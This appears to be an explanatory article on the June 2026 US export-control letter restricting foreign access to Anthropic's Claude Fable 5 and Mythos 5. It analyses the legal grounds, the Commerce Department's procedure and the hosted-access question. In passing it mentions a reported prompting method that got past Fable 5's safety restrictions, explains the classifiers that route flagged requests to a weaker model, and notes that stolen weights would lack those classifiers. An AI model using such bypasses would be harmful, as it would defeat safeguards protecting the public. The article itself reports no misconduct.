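# US Government Restrictions on the Overseas Supply of Frontier AI Models

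## What the June 2026 order did, and the terms it rests on

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, needed a US government license to supply its two newest models to anyone abroad or to any foreign person inside the United States. The models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, were frontier models, meaning they were at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The Commerce Department imposed the requirement under export control law, which lets the government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may go to which foreign destinations and people. The department had used that law on AI before, but almost entirely on the chips that models run on and the tools for making those chips.

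The main events were these:

- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners.
- 12 June: At 5:21pm Eastern time, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached the company. That evening Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, Americans included, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.
- 26 June: In a second letter, Lutnick freed Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners (organisations that the government and the developer agree may use a restricted model) and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under restriction.
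- 30 June: The department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back the next day.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the hour of the first letter, and the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the rest of the chronology. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the terms of 26 June.

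NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that Anthropic "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models. The requirement included deemed exports and deemed reexports, and it applied to any destination in the world and any "foreign person". The stated reason was a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A report by Amazon researchers of a way to prompt Fable 5 that gets past its safety restrictions prompted the government to act.

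### One underlying model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Anthropic's launch post describes Fable 5's classifiers, separate AI systems that check each exchange for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on another's answers to copy some of its abilities), an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously, knowing they would also catch harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the remaining sessions, Anthropic says, Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5.

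Mythos 5 is the version without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic at first offered it only through Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and for firms that build or run critical software. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Nvidia, had access to Mythos through the programme in early June. Anthropic limited access because, by its account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts.

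Mythos 5 is easy to confuse with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), and gave it to eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. Mythos 5 followed two months later as an upgrade at less than half the price. The government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had both been out for three days, and not the model that security teams had relied on since the spring. Lutnick's phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" is slightly imprecise, but Anthropic took the letter to cover only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and said that access to all its other models would continue.

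### How export controls work

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government license before sending a particular item to a particular place or person, or for a particular use. The State Department runs the controls on weapons. Civilian goods with military uses fall mainly to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and exercises them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

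Whether a company needs a license under the EAR depends first on whether the item is "subject to the EAR." That category covers everything located in the United States and everything of US origin wherever it is, with exclusions for things like published information. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that being subject to the EAR does not by itself create a duty to get a license; some other part of the regulations has to impose one.

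BIS can require a license for items on the Commerce Control List, which describes them by technical category. It can also require one because of the expected use or user, so a product that is not on the list may still need a license if it is headed for, say, a foreign missile programme. The June letter relied on this second route, under provisions about military intelligence.

The EAR also define the transactions that can require a license. The definitions below follow the regulations, and the examples use the simplest case, a file containing an AI model.

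- An export is an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". Sending the file from California to a customer's server in Frankfurt would be one.
- A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, as when the Frankfurt customer sends the file on to Singapore.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. The customer in Frankfurt might pass the file to a firm in Munich.
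- A deemed export happens without anything crossing a border. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The usual case is an engineer on a work visa who reads controlled design documents at an American office.
- A deemed reexport is the equivalent abroad, where the person who receives the technology comes from a third country.

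"Release" is defined as letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or passing such material on in speech or writing.

A couple of these terms have misled people who wrote about the order. Axios' *Scoop*, which broke the story, listed "domestic transfer" among the things that needed a license, which an ordinary reader would take to mean supply inside the United States. Under the EAR, an in-country transfer takes place only within a *foreign* country, and passing software from one American to another on American soil is not an export of any kind. So the letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans at home. They lost access because the company could not separate them from everyone else in time.

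The other term is "foreign person". As BIS explains in *Deemed Exports*, the deemed export rule exempts US citizens, lawful permanent residents and people with "protected individual" status. A French citizen with a green card is therefore not a foreign person, although the phrase "foreign nationals" in Anthropic's public statement would on its face include them. The legal category also covers organisations, so a company set up under foreign law is a foreign person even if every employee who works with the model is American.

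### Handing over weights and giving hosted access

All of the examples above involve a file passing from one party to another. For an AI model, that file would hold the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, copy it or train it further, and nobody can take it back. The classifiers are separate systems that would stay with the developer, so someone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would have something close to Mythos 5. The two would not be exactly the same, because Anthropic also trains the model itself to decline some dangerous requests.

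Anthropic's customers had only hosted access, in which the model stays on its provider's servers and people use it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). The user sends a prompt to the server and gets an answer back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* stresses that the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

Hosted access lets the provider screen requests, keep records and close accounts. Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic on these two models so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. The provider can also end the supply altogether, and quickly, as happened on the evening of 12 June.

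Hosted access still carries risks. A foreign intelligence officer with an account can use the model like any other customer, and an organisation that collects enough answers can attempt distillation. Controlling weights depends on preventing a single transfer, whereas a provider of hosted access has to keep deciding, for each account and request, whom to serve and with what. Export law developed around preventing transfers, and lawyers dispute whether its definition of an export covers hosted access at all.

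### Requests, orders and rules

Press coverage of that summer often used "restrictions" or "controls" for government actions with very different legal force.

Some were informal requests to hold back a model, which a company could refuse without breaking the law. An administration official told Axios that the letter resulted from the government's failed attempt to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models. OpenAI agreed to a request later in the month and at first limited its new model GPT-5.6 to selected partners whom the government had approved, Wingrove and Metz reported. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI is closer to a request than its name suggests. It provides for testing the most capable models before deployment, but developers take part voluntarily, and the White House deliberately left out licensing.

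The letter of 12 June was an order imposing a license requirement. It was what export lawyers call an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a license for stated exports, without publishing a rule. Harvard Law Review identified it as such, and in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress asked the department to confirm this. Such a letter takes effect when it arrives, and a company that ignores it faces penalties. Its contents can stay private, and outsiders could read this one only because Bloomberg published the text on 16 June.

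The letter imposed a license requirement, so Anthropic could apply for licenses and the department could have granted them. But no license existed at 5:21 on that Friday afternoon, so for the time being the requirement had the same effect as a ban on serving foreign users. The government can also change the terms of such a letter as easily as it can issue one. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", Axios reported.

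A published rule is slower and applies to every company whose exports fit its description. BIS publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The nearest example is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, from the last days of the Biden administration. According to GAO, Congress's audit agency, the rule required licenses for exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most advanced AI models. BIS published it on 15 January with a compliance date of 15 May, which gave companies four months to read it, object and prepare, while Anthropic had no such period in June 2026.

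The history of the AI Diffusion Rule shows why it helps to keep the categories apart. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, but Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* records that BIS at that point only instructed its enforcement officials not to enforce it. Many accounts, including Harvard Law Review's, nonetheless treat the rule as gone. Pillsbury, another law firm, later said that BIS might still formally rescind it. Consistent with this, the EAR still contained a paragraph on foreign-produced model weights on 7 April 2026. The United States thus still had a control on model weights in its regulations when the June letter went out, but its policy was not to enforce it.

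### Why the order was new

Before June 2026, "AI export controls" meant controls on hardware. The law firm Miller & Chevalier, reviewing 2025 and early 2026, listed new restrictions on certain companies' AI chips in April 2025, a warning in May 2025 about using Huawei's Ascend chips, the withdrawal of license-free treatment from three facilities in China, and a relaxation for some advanced chips in January 2026. The EAR also have special provisions on supercomputers in China and on the machines that make semiconductors. The reasoning is that chips are physical and countable, and that without them a rival can neither train a large model nor run one for many users.

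The AI Diffusion Rule was a narrow exception. It controlled the weights only of closed models, whose developers keep them private, and only if training took more than 10^26 computing operations. It did not cover closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, which anyone can download. The rule also exempted companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. An American developer in Anthropic's position could have sent its weights to most of the world under that exemption. The June order required Anthropic to have a license to serve any foreign customer anywhere, even for typed questions and answers.

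The government had controlled software before. It fought over encryption code in the 1990s, and the EAR still treat posting certain encryption software on a website where people abroad can download it as an export, unless the publisher takes adequate precautions. But in that case, the person abroad ends up with a copy. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent by Blocking* rightly argues that the order was new in applying powers built around discrete transfers of an identifiable item to a model that is continuously available through an API.

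Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order "unprecedented", which seems fair for what it restricted but less so for the method. Commerce had singled out individual companies' products before, as with the April 2025 chip restrictions, but it had not used a license requirement to cut foreign users off from a commercial AI service while the model stayed on its provider's servers.

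## The letter and its military-intelligence ground

Lutnick signed the letter of 12 June himself and addressed it to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. One long sentence imposed the license requirement, and a few more covered the legal grounds, the penalties and how to apply.

### What the letter required

The requirement covered "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", as quoted in Harvard Law Review. Lutnick named these two products and set no threshold of computing power or capability. The letter therefore did not apply to equally capable models from rivals, and Anthropic could not have determined from it whether its next release would also need a license.

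The worldwide reach covered both destinations and people. The trade outlet Cyber Security News, in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026), matches the part about destinations to the EAR's definitions of an export, a reexport and an in-country transfer. The part about people included Anthropic's own employees on work visas.

For those employees, the letter was stricter than the usual deemed export rule. Under that rule, an employer needs a license to share an item with a Canadian engineer in California only if exporting it to Canada would require one. Lutnick required a license for every country, so the same requirement applied to Canadians and Russians.

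The license had to be "individually-validated", an old export-control term for a license that BIS grants to a named applicant for particular transactions. Exporters can often avoid applying for one by using a license exception, a standing permission open to anyone who meets its conditions. But the provision Lutnick invoked allows only one exception, which covers the US government's own dealings. Anthropic therefore had no general permission to supply allied governments or long-standing customers.

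"Failure to comply will result in prompt criminal and civil penalties," Lutnick wrote, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. ECRA sets those penalties in the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties don't require proof of wilfulness and are capped at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS's *Penalties* lists the $300,000 figure, adjusted for inflation, as $374,474 from January 2025. The department can also revoke a company's licenses and bar it from exporting.

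The total penalty for a hosted service would depend on what counts as one violation, which the statute does not define. If BIS counted each foreign customer as a violation, a thousand customers would expose Anthropic to about $374 million. If it counted each request, the total would have no practical limit.

"Prompt" exaggerated how quickly the department could impose civil penalties, because it must first give notice and the opportunity for a formal hearing. BIS can act faster by issuing a temporary denial order without hearing from the company first. The order suspends the company's export privileges for up to 180 days, which might well hurt a company with customers all over the world more than a fine would.

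The letter had no expiry or review date. The requirement ran "until further notice", which in practice meant until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it. On 26 June Lutnick reserved the right to change both the list of trusted partners and the "scope of license requirements", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

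Lutnick stated the conclusion that the regulation requires, in the regulation's own words, but left out the facts behind it. He did not mention software vulnerabilities or the Amazon research, or explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Press accounts seem to disagree about whether he gave a reason, but both are partly right. Bloomberg, in a report carried by NewsTimes, wrote that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, in a report carried by iTnews, wrote that he had warned of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users.

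He did cite two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). They are section 744.22(b) of the EAR, on military intelligence, and section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, on emerging technology. Both presuppose that supplying the models is an export, which lawyers dispute for hosted access.

### How an is-informed letter works

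Congress gave the Commerce Secretary the power to notify people individually that a specific transaction needs a license. BIS has written that power into several provisions in part 744 of the EAR, each for a different danger. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), the BIS rule that created section 744.22, lists the other provisions. They cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work, military users in certain countries, and diversion to organisations on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need special scrutiny.

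To send a letter under one of these provisions, BIS must find an "unacceptable risk" that the item will go to a use or user the provision describes. It does not have to find that the exporter did anything wrong or knew about that use or user. This is the main difference between letters under paragraph (b) of section 744.22 and the ordinary prohibition in paragraph (a), under which a company needs a license only if it has "knowledge" that an item is meant for military intelligence.

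BIS can then inform the company by "specific notice". The notice takes effect immediately, and section 744.22 provides no grace period. Under the 2021 rule, a company that receives such a letter while goods are in transit may not proceed with the transaction until it has a license. With physical goods, the urgency is easy to explain, since an exporter given a month's warning could ship a month's stock. A hosted service has no stock to ship early, but it supplies its customers continuously, so Anthropic faced a possible violation with the next foreign request. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

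A company that wants to keep exporting applies for a license through SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system. Section 744.22 requires it to state on the form that the application arises from that section and to disclose everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user involved. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review license applications along with Commerce. The regulation sets a "presumption of denial," which means they deny the application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise.

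The alternative is to get BIS to change or withdraw the letter, which is how Anthropic obtained relief. Axios reported that under the letter of 26 June, issued after the department had evaluated the "diversion risks", "a license will no longer be required" to supply Mythos 5 to the entities in an annex. This was much better for Anthropic than a license, since it did not have to apply separately for each partner or overcome a presumption of denial. But it depended entirely on persuading the department. Section 744.22 has no criteria for withdrawing a letter and no procedure for contesting the finding of risk. The other route is through the courts, where Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside.

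### The chip letters of 2022 and 2025

Commerce had used letters of this kind "fairly regularly" for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters often come before a broader public rule. The department does not publish them, so outsiders mostly learn of them from listed companies, which have to tell investors about anything that could cut their sales.

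Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, disclosed one such letter in a securities filing at the end of August 2022. The government had told it on 26 August that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China, Hong Kong and Russia. The requirement also covered systems containing those chips and any future Nvidia chip of roughly equal performance. The government's stated concern was that the products could be used by, or diverted to, military end users in China and Russia. Six weeks later, BIS published a general rule that controlled exports of advanced chips to China by all companies.

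In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within that rule, to China, Hong Kong, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes, or to companies with headquarters or parents there. The requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory and interconnect bandwidth. The stated risk this time was that the chips would be used in a supercomputer in China. Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion.

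A month later BIS sent letters to the main suppliers of chip-design software, including Synopsys and Cadence, restricting sales to China. It withdrew them within weeks, in early July 2025, as part of a trade understanding with Beijing. BIS had therefore already used this method on software before Anthropic's case.

Like the letter to Anthropic, these letters were private notices to one company, took effect immediately, and included a finding about risk. Unlike it, the chip letters described their items partly by technical performance, so the company could tell which future products would be covered. They also applied to countries connected to the stated danger. In 2022 the restricted destinations were the same countries whose users BIS was concerned about. In 2025 BIS went somewhat further, adding other embargoed countries to China, presumably because chips could pass through them. Just Security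 called the breadth of the June order unprecedented before its text was public, and the published text supports that description.

### What section 744.22 covers

The June letter relies on section 744.22, which BIS added in January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration. ECRA had directed the president to control what Americans do for foreign military intelligence services, and BIS implemented this with a rule on the activities of US persons. BIS reasoned that the rule would have limited effect unless exports of goods, software and technology to the same services also needed a license, so it used section 744.22 to require one.

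BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* currently lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus two country groups that cover Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Amendments after the 2021 version added Belarus, Burma and Cambodia.

A military-intelligence end user is "any intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed services", or of a national guard. The regulation names some of these organizations, including Russia's GRU, North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. Within the listed countries these are only examples, so a Chinese naval intelligence unit counts even though it isn't named. Outside those countries only the named bodies count, so the definition covers a GRU office in Vienna but not French or Saudi military intelligence.

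The definition of a military-intelligence end use is narrower than the phrase suggests. It covers developing, producing, operating, installing, maintaining or repairing military items, or incorporating something into them, where those items support a military-intelligence end user. Military items here are those on the US Munitions List or in certain military categories of the Commerce Control List. An officer's use of a model to summarise intercepted emails may therefore fall outside the definition, unless the work is part of operating a listed military system.

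Harvard Law Review faults Lutnick for not explaining which end uses Fable and Mythos enabled. But paragraph (b) lets BIS act on a risk of diversion to either an end use or an end user. Commerce could therefore base the whole letter on the risk that the item would reach an end user such as the GRU, regardless of what the GRU would do with it. It would still have to explain why it thought the GRU or its Chinese counterpart was likely to get access, and the letter did not do that either.

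The section does not define "unacceptable risk", the test for all of this. It sets no minimum probability or standard of evidence, and it does not require BIS to compare the item with what the foreign service could get elsewhere. An official could reasonably read the test as a sliding scale, on which a small chance of a very harmful diversion is enough. On that reading, BIS would need less evidence of actual diversion for a more dangerous model.

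Commerce probably chose section 744.22 because it applies to "any item subject to the EAR", whether or not the item appears on the Commerce Control List. The older military end-user rule, section 744.21, requires a license for exports to China only if the item is on a particular list. BIS gave this gap as its reason for writing section 744.22. Commerce wanted to restrict an AI model within days and had stopped enforcing the only rule on model weights, so it was convenient to use a provision that did not require classifying the item first.

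#### Civilian intelligence services

Section 744.22 does not cover the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, or the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Its definition covers only the intelligence arms of the armed forces and refers to section 744.21 for other government intelligence bodies. This division comes from the 2021 rule, in which BIS moved military intelligence from section 744.21 to the new, stricter section 744.22 and left civilian agencies where they were.

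The letter's ground is therefore oddly narrow if the worry was that a foreign state would use the models to break into computer networks, since a civilian spy agency is as likely a suspect as a military one. A finding that the Ministry of State Security was about to get access to Mythos 5 would not by itself have satisfied section 744.22(b). Commerce would also have needed to determine that the ministry might pass the model, or what it found with the model, to the armed forces.

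The letter could also have cited *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, a related rule under which BIS can also issue is-informed letters. Its definition of a military end user includes government intelligence organisations, so a letter citing both sections would have covered both civilian and military services. None of the published accounts of Lutnick's letter mentions section 744.21, and the omission is hard to explain except by haste.

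### Ten countries and a worldwide ban

The letter covered every country, although Section 744.22 lists ten. Harvard Law Review calls the choice of provision odd. Mayer Brown says a worldwide requirement on military-intelligence grounds, "regardless of country or end use", is unprecedented.

Commerce can reasonably answer that paragraph (b) does not limit the license requirement to exports bound for the listed countries. BIS may require a license to export any item because of a risk of diversion, and diverted goods are by definition first sent somewhere else. A GRU officer would get access to Claude through a company in Cyprus, a student in Berlin or an account bought from a reseller, rather than sign up from Moscow under his employer's name. The section allows for this by covering the listed countries' services "wherever located". A requirement limited to exports to the ten countries would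 have stopped almost none of this access.

Hosted access strengthens the argument in one respect, because someone can pass a login from Berlin to Moscow in seconds. A chip sold to a German company stays in Germany until someone physically moves it, and export officers can visit the company to check. The concern about who might use the models was also plausible. Mayer Brown, which criticizes the letter's reach, accepts that the finding of risk "has a factual basis in public record", given the models' reported offensive abilities.

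The argument has no obvious limit. Almost any American product sold abroad could reach a military intelligence service through an intermediary. If that possibility were enough, BIS could require a license for any item to any country, and the list of ten would serve no purpose. Paragraph (b) also refers to "specific exports". Commerce can reply that its letter specified the exporter and the items, but it specified nothing else, since the requirement covers every foreign customer. In both Nvidia cases, BIS did name destinations.

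Commerce could try to limit the reach of its argument by pointing to the severity of the harm. Most products would help the GRU little, whereas a model that finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than nearly all human experts might help it a great deal. This difference is real and is probably the government's best case. But the argument would then depend more on what the model would add than on who might get it, and the letter contained nothing on either point.

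Nationality is also a poor guide to diversion. The letter stopped a Canadian safety researcher at Anthropic's San Francisco office from working with the model, but not a company incorporated in Delaware from buying access. An organisation set up under US law is not a foreign person, even if a foreign intelligence service set it up. Paragraph (a) already prohibits knowingly serving such a front, but an is-informed letter is meant to cover cases the exporter does not know about.

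The licensing procedure shows the mismatch even more clearly. Suppose Anthropic had applied for a license to serve a hospital in Toronto. It would have had to provide all known information about the military-intelligence end use, though there was none, and reviewers would have had to apply a presumption of denial. BIS wrote these procedures for a small number of suspicious transactions. When it issued the 2021 rule, it estimated that all the new controls together would produce at most 40 additional license applications a year. The department would have had to either refuse licenses for a large number of harmless customers or disregard its own review policy.

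The partial relief of 26 June is evidence that a narrower restriction was possible. Lutnick exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff, which is roughly the distinction one would draw if the concern were diversion. But he did so after two weeks of daily contact with the company, and after Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and releases, so the relief does not show that Commerce could have drawn the same distinction on the first evening.

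Most expert critics have concluded that the military-intelligence ground was a pretext or a stretch. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce policy adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products", according to Gizmodo. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the document a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". On the text of section 744.22 alone, Commerce could probably defend a license requirement for countries or types of customer where it had some reason to expect diversion, but a requirement for everyone is much harder to defend. The letter reads more like a product recall, framed in terms of diversion because those were the terms available in the regulation.

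### The second ground: interim controls on emerging technology

Section 4817 of ECRA has no list of countries and does not mention military intelligence, so on its face it fits a worldwide restriction better, but its procedure is a difficulty. Cyber Security News describes the letter as the first use of section 4817 against a commercially available AI model.

The section, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, works in two stages. Subsection (a) sets up a regular process, led by the president with the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing control lists do not cover. The agencies must draw on public and classified information and on expert advisory committees, and must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its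 development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. The process must also include a public notice and comment period.

Subsection (b)(1) then directs the Commerce Secretary to control the technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". He can publish regulations or use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress plainly had is-informed letters in mind. This is Lutnick's strongest textual support, and it rebuts the objection that a private letter is an improper way to control a new technology.

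But the statute lets the Secretary impose interim controls by letter only after an interagency process has identified the technology. The controls are more naturally read as filling the time between that identification and a full regulation. Commerce might argue, with some basis, that "interim" implies an unfinished process and so allows controls while identification is still under way, since a control that had to wait for public comment would be useless in an emergency.

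An identification should leave evidence. The public would have had a chance to comment. The Secretary of State would have had to propose the technology to the international groups that coordinate export controls, and Commerce would have had to report to Congress on its actions at least every 180 days. In 2018, BIS named artificial intelligence among fourteen broad fields when it asked for comments on how to identify emerging technologies. But asking for comments on a field does not identify a technology within it, let alone two models released eight years later.

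Two further parts of section 4817 count against the letter, though less heavily. Subsection (b)(2)(B) requires the Secretary, when deciding how strict a control should be, to take into account the lists of countries to which the United States restricts exports, and the potential end uses and end users. A duty to take something into account is weak, but a control that treats Canada exactly like North Korea gives little sign that the Secretary considered those lists.

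Section 4817 also contains a mandatory exception that some of the commentary has overlooked. It forbids the Secretary to control any technology described in section 1702(b) of the same title, where the main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, bars controls on "informational materials" such as books and films. Harvard Law Review describes this bar as a limit that the EAR lack, which is correct for most export controls but not for those under section 4817. If a model or its answers count as informational material, as Legion LegalTech argues in its lawsuit, the exception could be used directly against Lutnick's second ground. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that a frontier model resembles a book, and the exception would not help against section 744.22.

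### The questions from Congress and Kessler's answers

On 18 June, six days after the letter, Representatives Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, both Democrats, and Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, wrote to Lutnick. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which Liccardo's office published, they asked twelve questions and requested a response by 26 June, with a classified meeting if necessary.

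In several questions about the law, the members asked Lutnick to confirm that he had acted under section 744.22(b), to name every other authority he relied on, and to explain whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as emerging technology. Their citation for that process, section 4817(b)(2)(B), is wrong, but the error does not affect the substance of the question. That paragraph contains only the considerations about countries and end users, and the process is in subsection (a).

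The members also asked what the factual basis was for the risk of military-intelligence end use, which technical evaluations supported it, and who had carried them out. They asked whether other public models, including ones whose weights anyone can download, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them against the same standard. Finally, they asked when officials had first raised their concern with Anthropic, and whether the company had a chance to fix the problem before the order arrived.

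The members also asked what the criteria were for rescinding the requirement, restoring public access and granting a license, and who would decide. Neither the letter nor the regulation describes how the requirement could end. Finally, they asked whether other developers had received such letters or would, and whether the department would go through public rulemaking if it meant to apply the control generally.

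Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, testified at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July that the June letter had not gone through interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He said that State, Defense and Energy review license applications, but that BIS does not need their formal sign-off for an is-informed letter: "We don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process."

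Kessler said less about the evidence. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment is done elsewhere in the department, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. His answer did not establish what CAISI had found about these two models, or whether anyone there had considered military intelligence services at all. A technical evaluation can establish that a model finds software flaws, but intelligence analysts would have to judge how likely the GRU is to get an account.

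Members of both parties were uneasy about the method. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies more closely before funding more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

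Kessler was right about the procedure under section 744.22(b), which requires no consultation outside BIS. Elsewhere, ECRA includes a nonbinding "sense of Congress" that export controls should be consistent with the U.S. Code's reference procedures for license applications, set out in a 1995 executive order. His answer does not work for section 4817, which begins with a process involving several departments. If no such process had identified the two models, or a technology that included them, Lutnick had nothing to place under interim control. The letter would then have to rest on section 744.22 alone, which fits a worldwide ban less well than section 4817 does.

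## Whether using a model over the internet is an export

Both of Lutnick's legal grounds let the Commerce Department require a license only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. Suppose a developer in Toronto types a question into Claude and reads the answer. If nothing in that exchange is an export, the letter of 12 June did not require a license for it, however dangerous the model is.

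Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might have been controlling, each with a different legal answer: the model's weights, the dangerous content it can produce, and any access to the running model.

Whether using a model over the internet is an export depends on a few words in the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations. *Technology Definitions*, a page from DTSA, the Pentagon's export control agency, reproduces the definition of technology as information "necessary" for the development, production, use, operation or repair of an item, among other activities. An ordinary export requires an "actual shipment or transmission" out of the country under section 734.13. For deemed exports, section 734.15 treats an inspection as a release only if it "reveals" technology or source code.

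### The weights

The weights are the easiest case, because sending them abroad is plainly a transmission out of the United States. They also fit the definition of technology fairly well, since they are information needed to operate the model. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". BIS took the same view in January 2025, when it added model weights to the Commerce Control List as entry 4E091. The E marks the entry as technology, whereas a D would mark it as software.

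Someone could argue that weights are more like object code, the form of a program that a computer executes and a person can't usefully read. Section 734.13 covers releases of technology and source code inside the United States "but not object code", so on this view a Canadian engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco could handle the weights without a deemed export. Sending the weights to Canada would still be an export. The 2025 entry is good evidence that BIS would reject the argument, but BIS has since deleted it, and a court would have to work from the general definition.

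The regulation also covers "otherwise transferring" technology, so it can apply to model weights even if a file of billions of numbers doesn't clearly "reveal" anything to the engineer who opens it. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that the agency kept those words because releases are only a subset of transfers. An engineer therefore receives the weights by copying them to her own machine, whether or not she learns anything by looking at them, but not by merely having a password she never uses.

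A control on weights alone would have covered some of Anthropic's employees but none of its ordinary customers. Rozenshtein points out that it might have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### The running model

The law firm Mayer Brown interprets the June letter as treating hosted access to a model as a release, and calls that interpretation novel. BIS had told cloud companies roughly the opposite for 17 years.

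It did so mainly in three advisory opinions, which are written answers to questions about how the EAR apply to a particular set of facts. In the earliest, BIS (2009) concluded that renting out computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. Sending controlled software or a non-public technical manual to the customer would still be an export. BIS added that the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality, a check that Anthropic could not make in June 2026.

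The January 2011 opinion dealt with a cloud provider's own foreign staff. Export Law Blog quotes BIS as concluding that the provider makes no deemed export when a foreign network administrator monitors customers' stored technology, because the provider is not an "exporter". The blog objected that giving a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed export, even by someone who exports nothing in the ordinary sense. The objection seems right. In any case, the opinion would help Anthropic little with its own engineers, because it concerned customers' data and the weights belong to Anthropic.

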